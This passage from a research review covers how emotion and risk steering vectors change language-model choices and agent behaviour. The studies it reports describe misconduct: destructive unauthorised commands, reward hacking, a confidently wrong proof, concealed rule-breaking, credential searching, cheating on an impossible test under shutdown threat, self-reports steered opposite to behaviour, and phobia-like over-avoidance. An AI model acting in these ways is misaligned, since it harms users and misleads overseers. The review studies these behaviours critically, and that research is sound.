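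Glover used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. For each experience, the method takes the 50 features whose activity differs most from the average over all the experiences, and adds up their directions in proportion to their activity. Glover calls the resulting vector, Δr, an echo. When a similar context appears, the program injects it:

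r′ = r + α × (‖r̄‖ / ‖Δr‖) × Δr

Here r is the model's activations at one token, ‖r̄‖ is their typical length, and ‖Δr‖ is the length of the echo. The fraction scales the echo to that typical length, so α = 0.20 adds a vector one fifth that long.

The echo goes into layer 22, but the program decides whether to use it by looking at layer 7, where the features have more to do with the scene being described. It compares the features that are unusually active now with those that were unusually active during the experience:

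similarity = shared features / √(features then × features now)

If a remembered situation has 40 features, the current one has 90, and they share 30, their similarity is 0.5. This method found the right memory in 19 of 20 tests, although it was less reliable at distinguishing two places of the same kind, such as two warehouses.

Glover compared four conditions: no memory, a written memory of what had happened, the echo alone, and both together. Glover meant the written memory alone to resemble Damasio's patients, who knew which choices were bad but lacked the feeling, and the combination to resemble a healthy person.

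The first test measured how threatening the model made new places seem. Its memories included three frightening events in a warehouse district, such as a robbery, and three pleasant ones in a market. The model continued stories set in seven places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not told the condition, rated the threat in each continuation from 1 to 10. For a dark residential street, the average rose from 3.45 with no memory to 4.88 with the echo. For the sunny market, it fell from 2.45 to 1.80. Across all the places, each step up in similarity to the warehouse district raised the rating by 0.56 without memory and by 0.80 with the echo (p = 0.011). The increase was larger with the written memory (1.20), and adding the echo to it brought no further gain (1.13).

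In the second test, Gemma chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured or delayed, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. It tended to choose blue whatever the story, and also to choose the first option. An α of 0.05 had changed the stories but had no effect on the choices, so Glover raised it to 0.20. Each condition had 40 valid answers, 20 for each order of the paths.

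| Condition | Chose the safer path | When the bad path came first | When the safer path came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Echo alone | 22% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Written memory | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The last column follows by arithmetic from the other two.

### Whether the echo works as a somatic marker

Glover concludes that the echo turns knowledge into action, as Damasio thought feelings do. The rise from 52% to 80% is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the results by option order suggest a more ordinary explanation. With the written memory alone, the model took whichever path came first in 37 of 40 trials. The echo helped only when the bad path came first, and describing the safer path first worked better than adding the echo.

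Any strong disturbance might weaken the model's habit of taking the first option, so that the written memory determines its choice. The experiment cannot rule this out, because Glover reports no test of a random vector, or of a mismatched one such as an echo of joy, in the choice task. Noise that only made the model choose at random would have moved the echo-alone condition towards 50%, but it stayed at 22%. However, the model had no written memory in that condition, so it had no stated reason to prefer the red path even if the habit weakened.

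*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows how much such controls matter. In its experiments, a model injected with a pain vector could press a relief button that would delete files. In one set-up, the model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described relief first, and in 9.4% when relief came second. In another test, a sadness vector had almost the same effect as the pain vector in two of four configurations. An injected emotion can therefore change how the order of options affects a model's response, and the effect may not be specific to that emotion.

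The echo at α = 0.20 was strong enough to turn about half of the outputs into unrelated stories, and Glover's percentages count only valid answers. If those outputs were the invalid ones, the 32 good choices with both kinds of memory came from about 80 attempts. That 40% success rate is lower than the 52% for the written memory alone. Discarding answers would not explain the whole effect, though. With the bad path first, 14 good choices in about 40 attempts would still be 35%, compared with 10% without the echo.

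A somatic marker also attaches to a particular option. Glover adds the same vector at every token, whether the model is writing about the red path or the blue one, so the echo doesn't indicate which path to avoid. This could explain why the echo had no effect alone, whereas the hidden valence in Berg and Kaiser's experiments, which was attached to one place, changed choices without help from the text. The echo also may not be purely emotional. Glover describes it as built from 310 features that responded only to emotional text, but the formula selects from all 16,384 features, so an echo of an injury might include facts about injuries.

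Glover calls the choice a simplified Iowa Gambling Task, but the model chose only once, after being conditioned on other travellers' outcomes, whereas Ho and colleagues' agents learned from their own wins and losses. The bad path also offered no larger reward to tempt the model, unlike the gambling task's bad decks. The experiment is evidence that a re-injected state can change how one small model uses a written warning, but it does not test whether the state would help an agent learn from its own losses.

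### Avoiding too much after one bad outcome

Glover warns that a stored emotion could produce something like a phobia. A coding agent that once caused an outage might refuse to release any software, even if most releases are safe. People's fears usually weaken after enough safe experiences, but Glover did not reliably reproduce this in the model.

This kind of avoidance lasts because the agent stops getting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose an option gains $10 nine times in ten and loses $40 otherwise, for an average gain of $5, and the alternative is worth nothing. An agent that takes the option 100 times earns about $500, while one that abandons it after the first loss takes it about ten times on average and earns about $50.

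Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, varied how broadly an agent's fear applied. Their agent moved along a simulated pavement where some steps ended the episode without any penalty, so it could not learn from ordinary training that those steps were dangerous. A memory network learned from 38 short examples of approaching the danger, and the agent lost reward whenever the resemblance between its behaviour and these examples passed a threshold. When the threshold was low, even a weak resemblance reduced the reward. Sanchez and colleagues compare this with generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may come to fear harmless details of a situation.

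The results show the downside of caution less clearly than that comparison suggests. Episodes lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150 without fear, and 129, 135 and 108 with low, middle and high thresholds. But the average task reward was 0.001 or less in every case, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from good demonstrations. The fearful agents mostly survived without reaching the goal. An older kind of fear, based on single images, made the agent less safe. It penalised the agent constantly, so ending the episode became the quickest way to stop the penalty, and episodes shortened to 61 steps.

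Language model agents can over-generalise without any emotional signal. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents new games with hidden rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent using Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own prompt to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) finds that agents make the same kind of mistake when they turn observations into rules, by dropping the conditions or becoming too certain.

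Keeping the full record lets an agent reconsider such a rule. With the model Kimi K3, Li and colleagues found that providing the complete history of past games worked at least as well as every method that condensed it into lessons. With Opus 5, however, the method that produced the overly broad rule had the highest average score of the memory methods. Its rules must have helped often enough to outweigh mistakes like that one.

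The timing of a warning can matter as much as its content. *Sentry* (2026) describes an agent that was shown its past lessons at all times. It found a suitable item but kept comparing alternatives and never acted. It worked better to show the same lessons only when a failure triggered them. A stored emotion that stays active throughout a task could similarly keep an agent from acting.

Some agents have the opposite fault, and stronger warnings do not always correct it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail because the text of the call is still in their context. Telling them not to repeat it did not help, but replacing the quoted call with a description of the failure eliminated exact repeats.

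A negative state might also affect which outcomes an agent remembers. Williams notes that bad moods make people and animals more likely to recall negative things, and that none of the three studies under review tested this in language models. If an anxious agent mostly retrieved its failures, each retrieval could make it more anxious and lead it to retrieve more failures.

SAGE suggests a way to prevent permanent avoidance. When the agent's fear is too high, the expert drives through the situation, so the agent still sees what happens there. When Hu and colleagues moved the agent to an unfamiliar route, fear and takeovers rose at first, then takeovers became less frequent as the agent adapted. A coding agent could similarly try a release it fears on a test server. To measure over-generalised avoidance, researchers could make an option produce one bad outcome, make it safe again, and count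 the rounds before the agent returns to it. They would also need to include options that only look similar, because an agent may return to the original option while still avoiding everything that resembles it.

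## Internal directions that change risk-taking without emotion

An emotion vector can change how much risk a model takes, but this doesn't show that models normally control risk through anything like emotion. A model could also have internal directions for risk-taking itself, such as one that separates bold choices from careful ones in a particular game. A fear vector might change risk-taking by activating such a direction or in some other way. Several groups have looked for these directions using instructions, personality descriptions and the models' own choices.

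### Nine ways to build a risk vector

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of building a vector for risk-taking in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Two methods contrasted task-specific instructions, such as "Take maximum risks" and "Be extremely cautious". Two others compared the model's activations on rounds where it leaned towards bold choices with those on rounds where it leaned towards careful ones, without using contrasting text. The other five used descriptions of a person. Some described attitudes to risk, such as putting a large share of one's income into a volatile stock, and others described broad personality traits without mentioning risk.

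The researchers tested each vector on two games. In the card task, the model gets 32 face-down cards, learns how many are loss cards and what each kind of card is worth, and says in advance how many it will turn over. In the balloon task, it says how many times it will pump a balloon that may burst at any point. The models also answered two questionnaires, one about personality and one about how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things.

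Kocielnik and colleagues added each vector, subtracted it, and recorded the difference between the two results, which they call the swing. They compared this swing with those from eight random directions. A vector counted as effective if its average swing was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table gives median effects as numbers of these standard deviations.

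| Source of the vector | Effective on the games | Median effect on the games | Effective on the questionnaires | Median effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 cases | 6.2 | 24 of 32 cases | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 cases | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 cases | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 cases | 6.6 to 8.9 |

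A model steered with a description of a risk-taker therefore usually described itself as more willing to take risks but played about as cautiously as before. People show a similar but smaller gap between self-description and behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with each other but correlated only weakly with their behaviour in risk tasks.

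The vectors built from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on the games, but only 7% of that effect carried over from one game to the other. One vector built from balloon choices had a swing of 1.63 log-odds in the balloon task. For a model evenly split between few and many pumps, that means roughly a 31% chance of many pumps when the vector is subtracted and 69% when it is added. In the card task, the same vector had a swing of 0.03 log-odds, less than one percentage point.

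These vectors may represent how favourable a round looks rather than a policy about risk. The card rounds differed in their odds and payoffs, so the model probably chose many cards in the rounds that looked most favourable. Adding the vector to a bad round might therefore lower the model's estimate of the danger rather than make it more willing to accept danger. Either way, the small carry-over is evidence against a single internal setting for risk that applies to every task.

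Turning more cards can raise or lower the expected score, depending on the payoffs. Suppose one card in 32 is a loss card, every other card adds 10 points, and the loss card wipes out the round's gains and takes away another 250 points. Turning four cards then gains about 4 points on average, while turning ten loses about 9. If the loss card takes away only 50 points, turning four gains about 29 and turning ten about 53. The same vector could therefore improve play in one round and worsen it in another. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much risk the models took, not how well they chose.

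The researchers computed the choice vectors from activations at the moment of decision, and most of the description vectors from activations on unrelated neutral text. That difference alone could explain why only the choice vectors changed behaviour. But putting the same descriptions in the prompt, which removes the difference, again affected self-description much more than behaviour.

### Removing the surface cues

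Vectors from task instructions were the only ones that often changed both self-description and behaviour, as we would expect from a general disposition towards risk. But one instruction also told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector could raise the number of cards flipped just by making the model prefer large numbers.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for surface features. One came from "Always turn over many cards" against "few cards", with no mention of risk. In the card task, it had a larger swing than the command to take maximum risks (2.9 against 1.9). They then removed the surface features from each risk vector:

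v′ = v − (v · q₁)q₁ − (v · q₂)q₂ − …

Here v is the risk vector, and the q's are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the surface features. Each subtraction removes the part of v along one q. For example, with only two activations, if the risk vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the quantity direction is (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 0.6).

After this cleaning, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). This was too small for them to count as effective, even at eight times the usual strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

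The cleaning may have removed too much, because taking more risk in the card task means turning more cards. A preference for more cards is therefore part of following the instruction, not just a side effect of its wording. But the choice vectors kept most of their effect after the same cleaning, so a vector can increase risk-taking in these games without relying mainly on a preference for large numbers.

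### Opposite changes in reported and actual risk-taking

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description, which suggested that the two could be controlled separately. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a behaviour vector B with a self-description vector S:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The sign s was +1 to push reported and actual risk-taking in the same direction and −1 to push them in opposite directions. The researchers then rescaled the combined direction to length one. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking changed in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they changed in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall (69% to 89% depending on the model), so a steered model could describe itself as more cautious while turning over more cards.

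These percentages are based only on the direction of each change, so some changes may be small. A heavier weight on self-description made opposite changes more common but weakened the effect on behaviour. Still, an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would get the direction wrong in most of these cases.

### Setting one's own bets and goals

A model may also take more risk because of what the task allows or asks for. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave models $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so the best policy was to stop immediately. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model chose how much to bet.

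| Model | Went bankrupt with fixed bets | Went bankrupt with its own bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |

Part of this rise comes simply from being able to bet more, because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go broke, while one who bets everything needs only one. So Lee and colleagues also compared games with the same maximum bet. With a maximum of $30, GPT-4o mini went bankrupt about 15 percentage points more often when it could choose its bets than when it had to bet the maximum. The bets it chose could not be larger than the fixed ones, so the extra bankruptcies must have come mainly from playing for longer.

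Goals had a similar effect in a second game, where the model could stop or choose among three gambles. All three lost 10% of the stake on average but differed in how much their results varied. Asking the four closed models to set a target raised their bankruptcy rate by about 25 percentage points. In the two open models, the rise was 2 points and could be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues compare this behaviour with human gambling addiction, but a target can justify bold bets without any craving. Suppose a player with $100 at the slot machine has to reach $200. Betting $10 at a time succeeds about 25% of the time. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything if that isn't enough, succeeds about 45% of the time. Bold betting is the better of these two strategies for reaching the target, although either player would have more money on average by stopping.

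What the models wrote also didn't match how they bet. Five of the six models wrote more about recovering losses when they could choose their bets. But the four closed models raised their bets more often after winning streaks (14.5% to 22% of the time) than after losing streaks (7% to 10%). A larger balance after a win could explain some of this. A researcher who read only the text might have concluded that the models were mainly chasing losses.

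### Readable directions that do not control choices

Lee and colleagues also examined the internals of the open models. The 2025 version of their paper reported that 441 interpretable features in Llama 3.1 8B affected whether the model kept gambling. In a 2026 revision, a readout built from such features tracked how risky the model's bets were, but steering with it did not change the bets. Steering with a direction built from the model's own betting did change them, and in Gemma the effect partly carried over to other gambling tasks.

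A model can therefore represent something about risk without using that representation to choose. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports another case in Gemma 3 4B. People often take more risk while a loss is still only on paper and less once they have settled it. The model had an internal direction that separated open gains and losses from settled ones, even in new prompts. If the model used this direction to decide how much to bet, steering it one way along the direction should have raised its bets, and steering it the other way should have lowered them. Instead, the average bet rose slightly both times, by 7 and 12 Swiss francs on a scale of 1 to 1,000, and the median change was zero.

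That result is weaker than it looks because the steering also had little effect on a question the direction should have influenced directly. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was settled, strong steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. Steering along this direction may have been a poor way to change whether the model treated outcomes as settled.

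Some interpretable features change financial choices. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) amplified a feature of Gemma 2 9B associated with avoidance and caution while the model chose between a stock-market fund and US government bonds. The probability of choosing bonds rose smoothly as they amplified the feature more, but it jumped when they told the model in the prompt to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk averse.

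They also offered the model two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so risk aversion gave it no reason to prefer the less valuable one. The model chose correctly at every strength of feature steering, but a strong enough prompt made it choose the $7 million project. Tak and colleagues saw a similar error when a fear-prompted model chose the option that saved fewer lives. Including choices like these in an emotion experiment would help distinguish greater caution from a general loss of judgment.

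Chen and colleagues also tested a feature for positive sentiment, which is closer to affect. The unsteered model rated 67.6% of news alerts about companies as good for the share price. Amplifying the feature raised this to 77.4%, and suppressing it lowered it to 58.4%. With the feature suppressed, the shares behind the remaining positive ratings had higher average returns, and the Sharpe ratio (return relative to variability) of a trading strategy based on the ratings rose from 4.24 to 4.51. This fits the explanation that the unsteered model rated too many alerts as good and that suppression made it more selective. The gain is modest, though, and the researchers found it by trying several steering strengths on the same data.

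### Fitting a vector to choices between gambles

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) started from the choices Gemma 2 9B made, rather than from a human label as the caution feature did. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with probabilities that varied between gambles. The model made 3,000 choices between two gambles, and after each choice the program kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a new random one. Gambles the model prefers stay in longer, so counting how often it chose each kind shows its preferences.

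The researchers then recorded the model's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was. They fitted a regression to predict the map from these activations and used its coefficients as the steering vector. For comparison, they built another vector by subtracting the average activations on words like "safety" from those on words like "danger".

They tested both vectors on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a guaranteed $3,000. Adding the vector fitted to choices made the model take more gambles, and subtracting it made the model take fewer. The word vector had little effect. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found that vectors derived from behaviour change behaviour more effectively than vectors derived from descriptions.

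The fitted vector also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 real activities. With the vector added, the model's text played down the danger, for example by calling something a minor offence. Kocielnik and colleagues' choice vectors did not have such broad effects, although the two studies used different tests and scaled their vectors differently.

The vector may represent how appealing an option is rather than risk preference. Almost any agent prefers a gamble with a better chance of $100, so the map must partly reflect how much each gamble is worth. If the vector represents appeal, adding it would make gambles more attractive and dangerous activities seem less dangerous, which the affect heuristic also predicts when someone likes an option. A vector can have this effect even if nobody used emotional material to build it. To check whether the effect depends on valence, researchers could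 remove any overlap with a valence vector like Berg and Kaiser's and see whether the vector still changes choices.

### Comparing an emotion vector with a risk vector

Emotion vectors usually come from material that conveys the emotion, so they resemble Kocielnik and colleagues' description vectors more than their choice vectors. So even if an emotion vector makes a model sound frightened, it may not change the model's decisions. In Glover's experiments, what models said similarly differed from what they chose, and Marks and Vollberg saw the same kind of difference when they asked models to rate feelings about money.

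Emotion vectors can still change decisions, as the fear vectors in Tak and colleagues' and Zhou's studies did. In both cases, most of the effect seems to have come through what the model wrote before deciding. Kocielnik and colleagues' models gave a number immediately, so a description vector could not influence any reasoning first. Letting those models reason before choosing would show whether description vectors can affect behaviour.

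An emotion experiment should include a risk vector of equal strength as well as the usual random vector. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), adding a preference vector to the text of one task and subtracting it from the text of another controlled which task the model chose, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The random vector rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would change the choice, but a risk vector is needed to test whether fear has any effect that a direct push towards caution would not.

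The strength of a vector can be measured by its length or by its dose. Kocielnik and colleagues use dose, which scales each vector by how much the model's activations normally vary along it. If activations vary by 4 units along a choice vector and 0.5 along a description vector, a dose of 1 adds eight times as much of the choice vector as of the description vector. This could have favoured the choice vectors, although description vectors still had no reliable effect on behaviour at eight times the usual dose. Comparing vectors at equal length as well as equal dose would show whether a result depends on the scaling.

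A fear vector may also partly point in the same direction as a caution vector. Suppose both have length one and their overlap is 0.3, so that adding 10 units of the fear vector also adds 3 units towards caution. If adding 3 units of the caution vector alone changes the model's choices as much, the overlap can explain the whole effect. If adding the fear vector changes them much more, or still changes them after researchers remove the overlap, it affects the decision in some other way.

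Fear should also affect more than one kind of task. The choice vectors had strong effects in the game they came from but almost none in the other. If a single fear vector made the same model more cautious with lotteries, cards and damaged buildings, it would behave more like an emotion that carries over between situations than those vectors did.

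## Emotion steering in agents that carry out tasks

An agent that works with tools usually has to notice a risk before it can weigh it, whereas in a lottery the odds are given. For example, a coding agent that can't save its work because of a conflict may force the save through and overwrite a colleague's changes. An affect-like state could make the agent more willing to accept a risk it has noticed, or less likely to stop and look for risks.

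### Pleasant states and destructive commands

The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. Anthropic counts an action as destructive if it is hard or impossible to reverse and the user had not authorised it or had forbidden it.

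The researchers took transcripts of Anthropic's own coding sessions that contained a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had an early version of the model continue from there many times. The model could act immediately or first write a thinking block, a passage of reasoning that precedes an action. It was less destructive when it thought first, apparently because thinking drew its attention to the risks.

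They then steered the model with many different vectors, including emotion vectors and persona vectors, which represent personality traits. Three groups had reliable effects.

| Vectors added | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

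The same pattern appeared during ordinary work, without steering. Pleasant emotion vectors were more active in the steps before a destructive action than in the steps before a harmless thinking block in a similar transcript, and the other two groups were less active. But the model paused to think in every comparison case, so the difference may be between acting and pausing rather than between destructive and safe actions. Harmless commands that the model issued without thinking would be a better comparison.

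The size of the effect is also hard to judge. Anthropic reports the rate of destructive actions with a vector added minus the rate with it subtracted, but the text doesn't give either rate or the steering strengths. If the unsteered model were destructive 30% of the time, a 20-point difference could mean that adding the peacefulness vector raised the rate to 50%, or that subtracting it lowered the rate to 10%.

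Anthropic attributes the emotion results to valence, but arousal could also explain them, because the pleasant emotions it names are low in arousal and the unpleasant ones are high. Steering with excitement (pleasant, high arousal) and gloom (unpleasant, low arousal) would distinguish the two explanations.

Every transcript in the test had originally ended in a destructive action, so the test could measure how often steering prevented harm but not how often it interrupted harmless work. Frustration may only make the model more likely to pause in general, much as fear made Zhou's model more likely to issue red tags. Suppose one command in 1,000 is destructive, and an unpleasant state prevents 30% of the destructive commands but adds a pause before 5% of the others. Over 100,000 commands, it prevents 30 destructive ones and adds about 5,000 pauses, which is worthwhile if a destructive command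 is more than about 167 times as harmful as a pause. It would easily be worthwhile if each pause were a few seconds of thinking, but it might not be if the model stopped to wait for the user.

Newer models still have the underlying problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, while its internal activations indicate that it recognises them as transgressive. The tables of contents of that card, the card for Claude Opus 5, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list no repeat of the emotion-steering test.

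### Whether deliberation carries the effect

Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions push the model to act immediately, while unpleasant ones push it to stop and think. A pleasant state may signal that things are going well and need no further checking, which would fit the finding that happy card players relied more on their gut feelings. If so, the state makes the agent more impulsive without increasing its preference for risk.

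The persona vectors support this account. Adding perfectionism, which is not an unpleasant emotion, also increased thinking and reduced destructive actions. It seems to have the same effect as frustration because both make the model deliberate. Emotion may therefore have no special role here, since a vector for plain caution has the same effect.

However, the fact that thinking and destructive actions changed together does not prove that one caused the other. Suppose the unsteered model thinks first in 60% of cases, and is destructive 10% of the time after thinking and 50% of the time otherwise:

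0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%

If a relaxed state halves the share of cases with thinking, and changes nothing else, the rate becomes:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%

A measured rate of 38% would suggest that the whole effect comes from the model deliberating less often. A rate of 50% would mean that relaxation also changes what the model does after it has thought, or how it acts when it hasn't. The steering covered every token, including those in the thinking blocks, so it could have changed how the model reasoned as well as how often.

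Researchers could test this by making the model think before every action and steering it only until the thinking starts. If relaxation then had no effect on destructive actions, its usual effect would probably come from making the model skip deliberation. Researchers could also tell the model what a command would destroy and how likely that was. A relaxed model that was only impulsive should then decide as well as usual, because it would no longer have to discover the risk, but one that had become more tolerant of risk would still go ahead more often.

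### Desperation after repeated failure

Unpleasant states do not always accompany better behaviour. The Mythos Preview card also describes long episodes in which the model kept failing at a task. In one, it had to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated. The "desperate" vector became more active as its attempts failed, then less active when the model settled for proving a trivial special case. The model tried that approach 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof, while the vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active.

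In another episode, a broken tool returned no output, and the model tried to get a response 847 times. Frustration peaked early, and desperation built up more slowly. The model would have done better to report the fault after the first few attempts.

Anthropic adds that activation of these vectors sometimes rose before reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what the task's designers intended. Repeated failure could cause both the desperation and the cheating, so the correlation alone does not show that desperation causes the cheating. But Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, reports that in earlier experiments, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation or away from calm increased reward hacking.

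Peiris finds these results hard to reconcile with the idea that emotions drive the model's behaviour, because unpleasant states reduced destructive actions in one part of the card and preceded reward hacking in another. Peiris proposes instead that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or a clear way forward. Emotion vectors partly capture these representations because people use emotional words to describe such situations. On this account, perfectionism and paranoia have the same effect because both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

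The account is plausible, but the conflict is weaker than Peiris suggests. Two unpleasant emotions can have different effects, as Lerner and Keltner argued about fear and anger. The two kinds of misconduct also differ. A destructive command can come from acting too soon, while the reward hacking came after long effort, when more thinking may only have helped the model find a way to cheat. Satisfaction also rose while the model presented a wrong proof, which Peiris finds odd, but people feel satisfied when they believe they have succeeded, even if they are mistaken.

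The difference between the two accounts matters most for monitoring. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it. Anthropic analysed these cases with other interpretability tools and reported no emotion measurements. Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to the same cases. If their activations stayed flat while features for concealment were active, a monitor that tracked only desperation would miss the concealment. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises, which would count against desperation as the cause.

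### Valence, arousal and dominance in a planning agent

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, varied the dimensions of emotion separately. They steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance, which is the sense of being in control. To find each dimension, they gave the model the same task with contrasting emotional labels and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that differed most. Their method, E-STEER, then adds the direction these features represent:

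h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × (δ / δmax) × d

Here h is the model's activations, ‖h‖ is their length, d is a direction of length one, α is an overall strength, and δ is the setting on a scale from −10 to 10. A setting of +6 adds twice as much as +3.

The agent had a planner, a decider that checked plans and chose the final answer, and an executor that used the tools. Its task was to answer questions that took several steps. The table compares its best or lowest results with its results in the neutral state, except where it compares positive with negative dominance. The percentages are relative, so a 16% improvement would raise a success rate of 50% to 58%.

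| Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable plans | Most at −3 (+33.2%) | Most at −3 (+0.3%) | 79.8% more when positive than when negative |
| Replanning | Least at +6 (−23.2%) | Least at +3 (−46.0%) | 37.6% less when positive than when negative |
| Overall success | Best at −3 (+16.0%) | Best at +3 (+16.7%) | Best at +3 (+28.0%) |

The valence results fit the idea that a pleasant state reduces checking. The agent replanned least at a valence of +6. Its plans were most often workable at −3 and less often workable at higher or lower valences, so at +6 it seems to have revised its plans less even though they needed more revision. Overall success was highest in a slightly unpleasant state, which Sun and colleagues attribute to deeper analysis of the task.

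However, a pleasant state may have helped the decider choose between answers. At a valence of +3, it was most consistent in choosing the candidate answer the executor was most confident in. Sun and colleagues call this rational selection, but it is rational only if the executor's confidence is a good guide to which answer is right.

Overall success rose and then fell along all three dimensions, and the worst settings lowered it a lot. For valence, the gap between the best and worst success rates was 145% of the average rate, so if the average were 40%, the gap would be 58 percentage points. Steering with random features changed the results much less than steering with emotion features, which is evidence that the effects don't just come from strong steering damaging the model in general. But Sun and colleagues tried random features only on single logic questions and checked a second model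 only on single tasks, so neither check covered the agent.

The true gains are probably smaller than those in the table, because choosing the best setting after seeing the results favours settings that scored well by chance. Testing the agent at the chosen settings on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

Sun and colleagues also tested safety outside the agent. A valence of −3 reduced the rate of unsafe outputs by 52.7%, and high dominance reduced it even more. But at high dominance, the model often said only that it couldn't answer, so some of that improvement came from refusing more rather than recognising danger better.

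Anthropic found a different kind of reversal with steering strength. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to go on, while suppressing it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and strong amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that weak amplification activates the idea of the forbidden action, while strong amplification also activates its negative associations. The ten emotion vectors closest to this feature were all for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, such as hate and disgust, but the overlap was at most 0.13, so the feature was far from being an emotion vector.

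### Cheating on an impossible test

The forum post *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model played a coding assistant on its eighth and last attempt at an impossible test, under threat of shutdown if it failed. It could work honestly or use a forbidden shortcut that marked the test as passed. The shortcut differed in each of three scenarios, and most conditions had 50 runs. The table shows how often the model cheated under the strongest steering used, as a share of runs.

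| Scenario | No steering | Calm added | Calm and confidence added | Calm and confidence subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Second | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Third | 56% | 55% | 43% | Not tested |

In the first scenario, cheating rose from 26% to 44% when the researcher added calm and confidence, and fell to 4% when the researcher subtracted them. The fall is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.002), but the rise could be (p is about 0.06). In the second scenario, steering in either direction nearly eliminated cheating. That looks more like an effect of disturbing the model than of calm, and steering with a random vector of the same length would help show which it was.

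The difference between calm alone and calm with confidence may also come from stronger steering. The calm and confidence vectors had a similarity of 0.88 (1 means identical), so both mostly represented pleasantness. If the researcher added each at full strength, the combined vector was almost twice as long as the calm vector alone and pointed in nearly the same direction.

A language model judged whether each run counted as cheating, and the judgments were unreliable. Agreement between two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both judges scored another batch of runs in the first scenario. By Sonnet's scores, adding calm and confidence lowered the share of runs with cheating from 80% to 53%, but by Opus's scores it raised the share from 33% to 57%. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written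 with language models. That rule concerns the writing and not the data, but the data are too uncertain to support the claim that calm makes agents cheat.

A direction without an emotional label had more consistent effects. The researcher built it from stories about agents acting with or without permission, and removed its overlap with the calm direction. Adding it made the model cheat more in most scenarios, and subtracting it made the model cheat less. In the third scenario, where the prompt presented the agent as authorised, the cheating rate was 65% without steering, 72% with the direction added and 20% with it subtracted. The model's representation of what it was allowed to do seems to matter at least as much here as its affect-like state, although only Sonnet judged these runs.

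### Search and persistence

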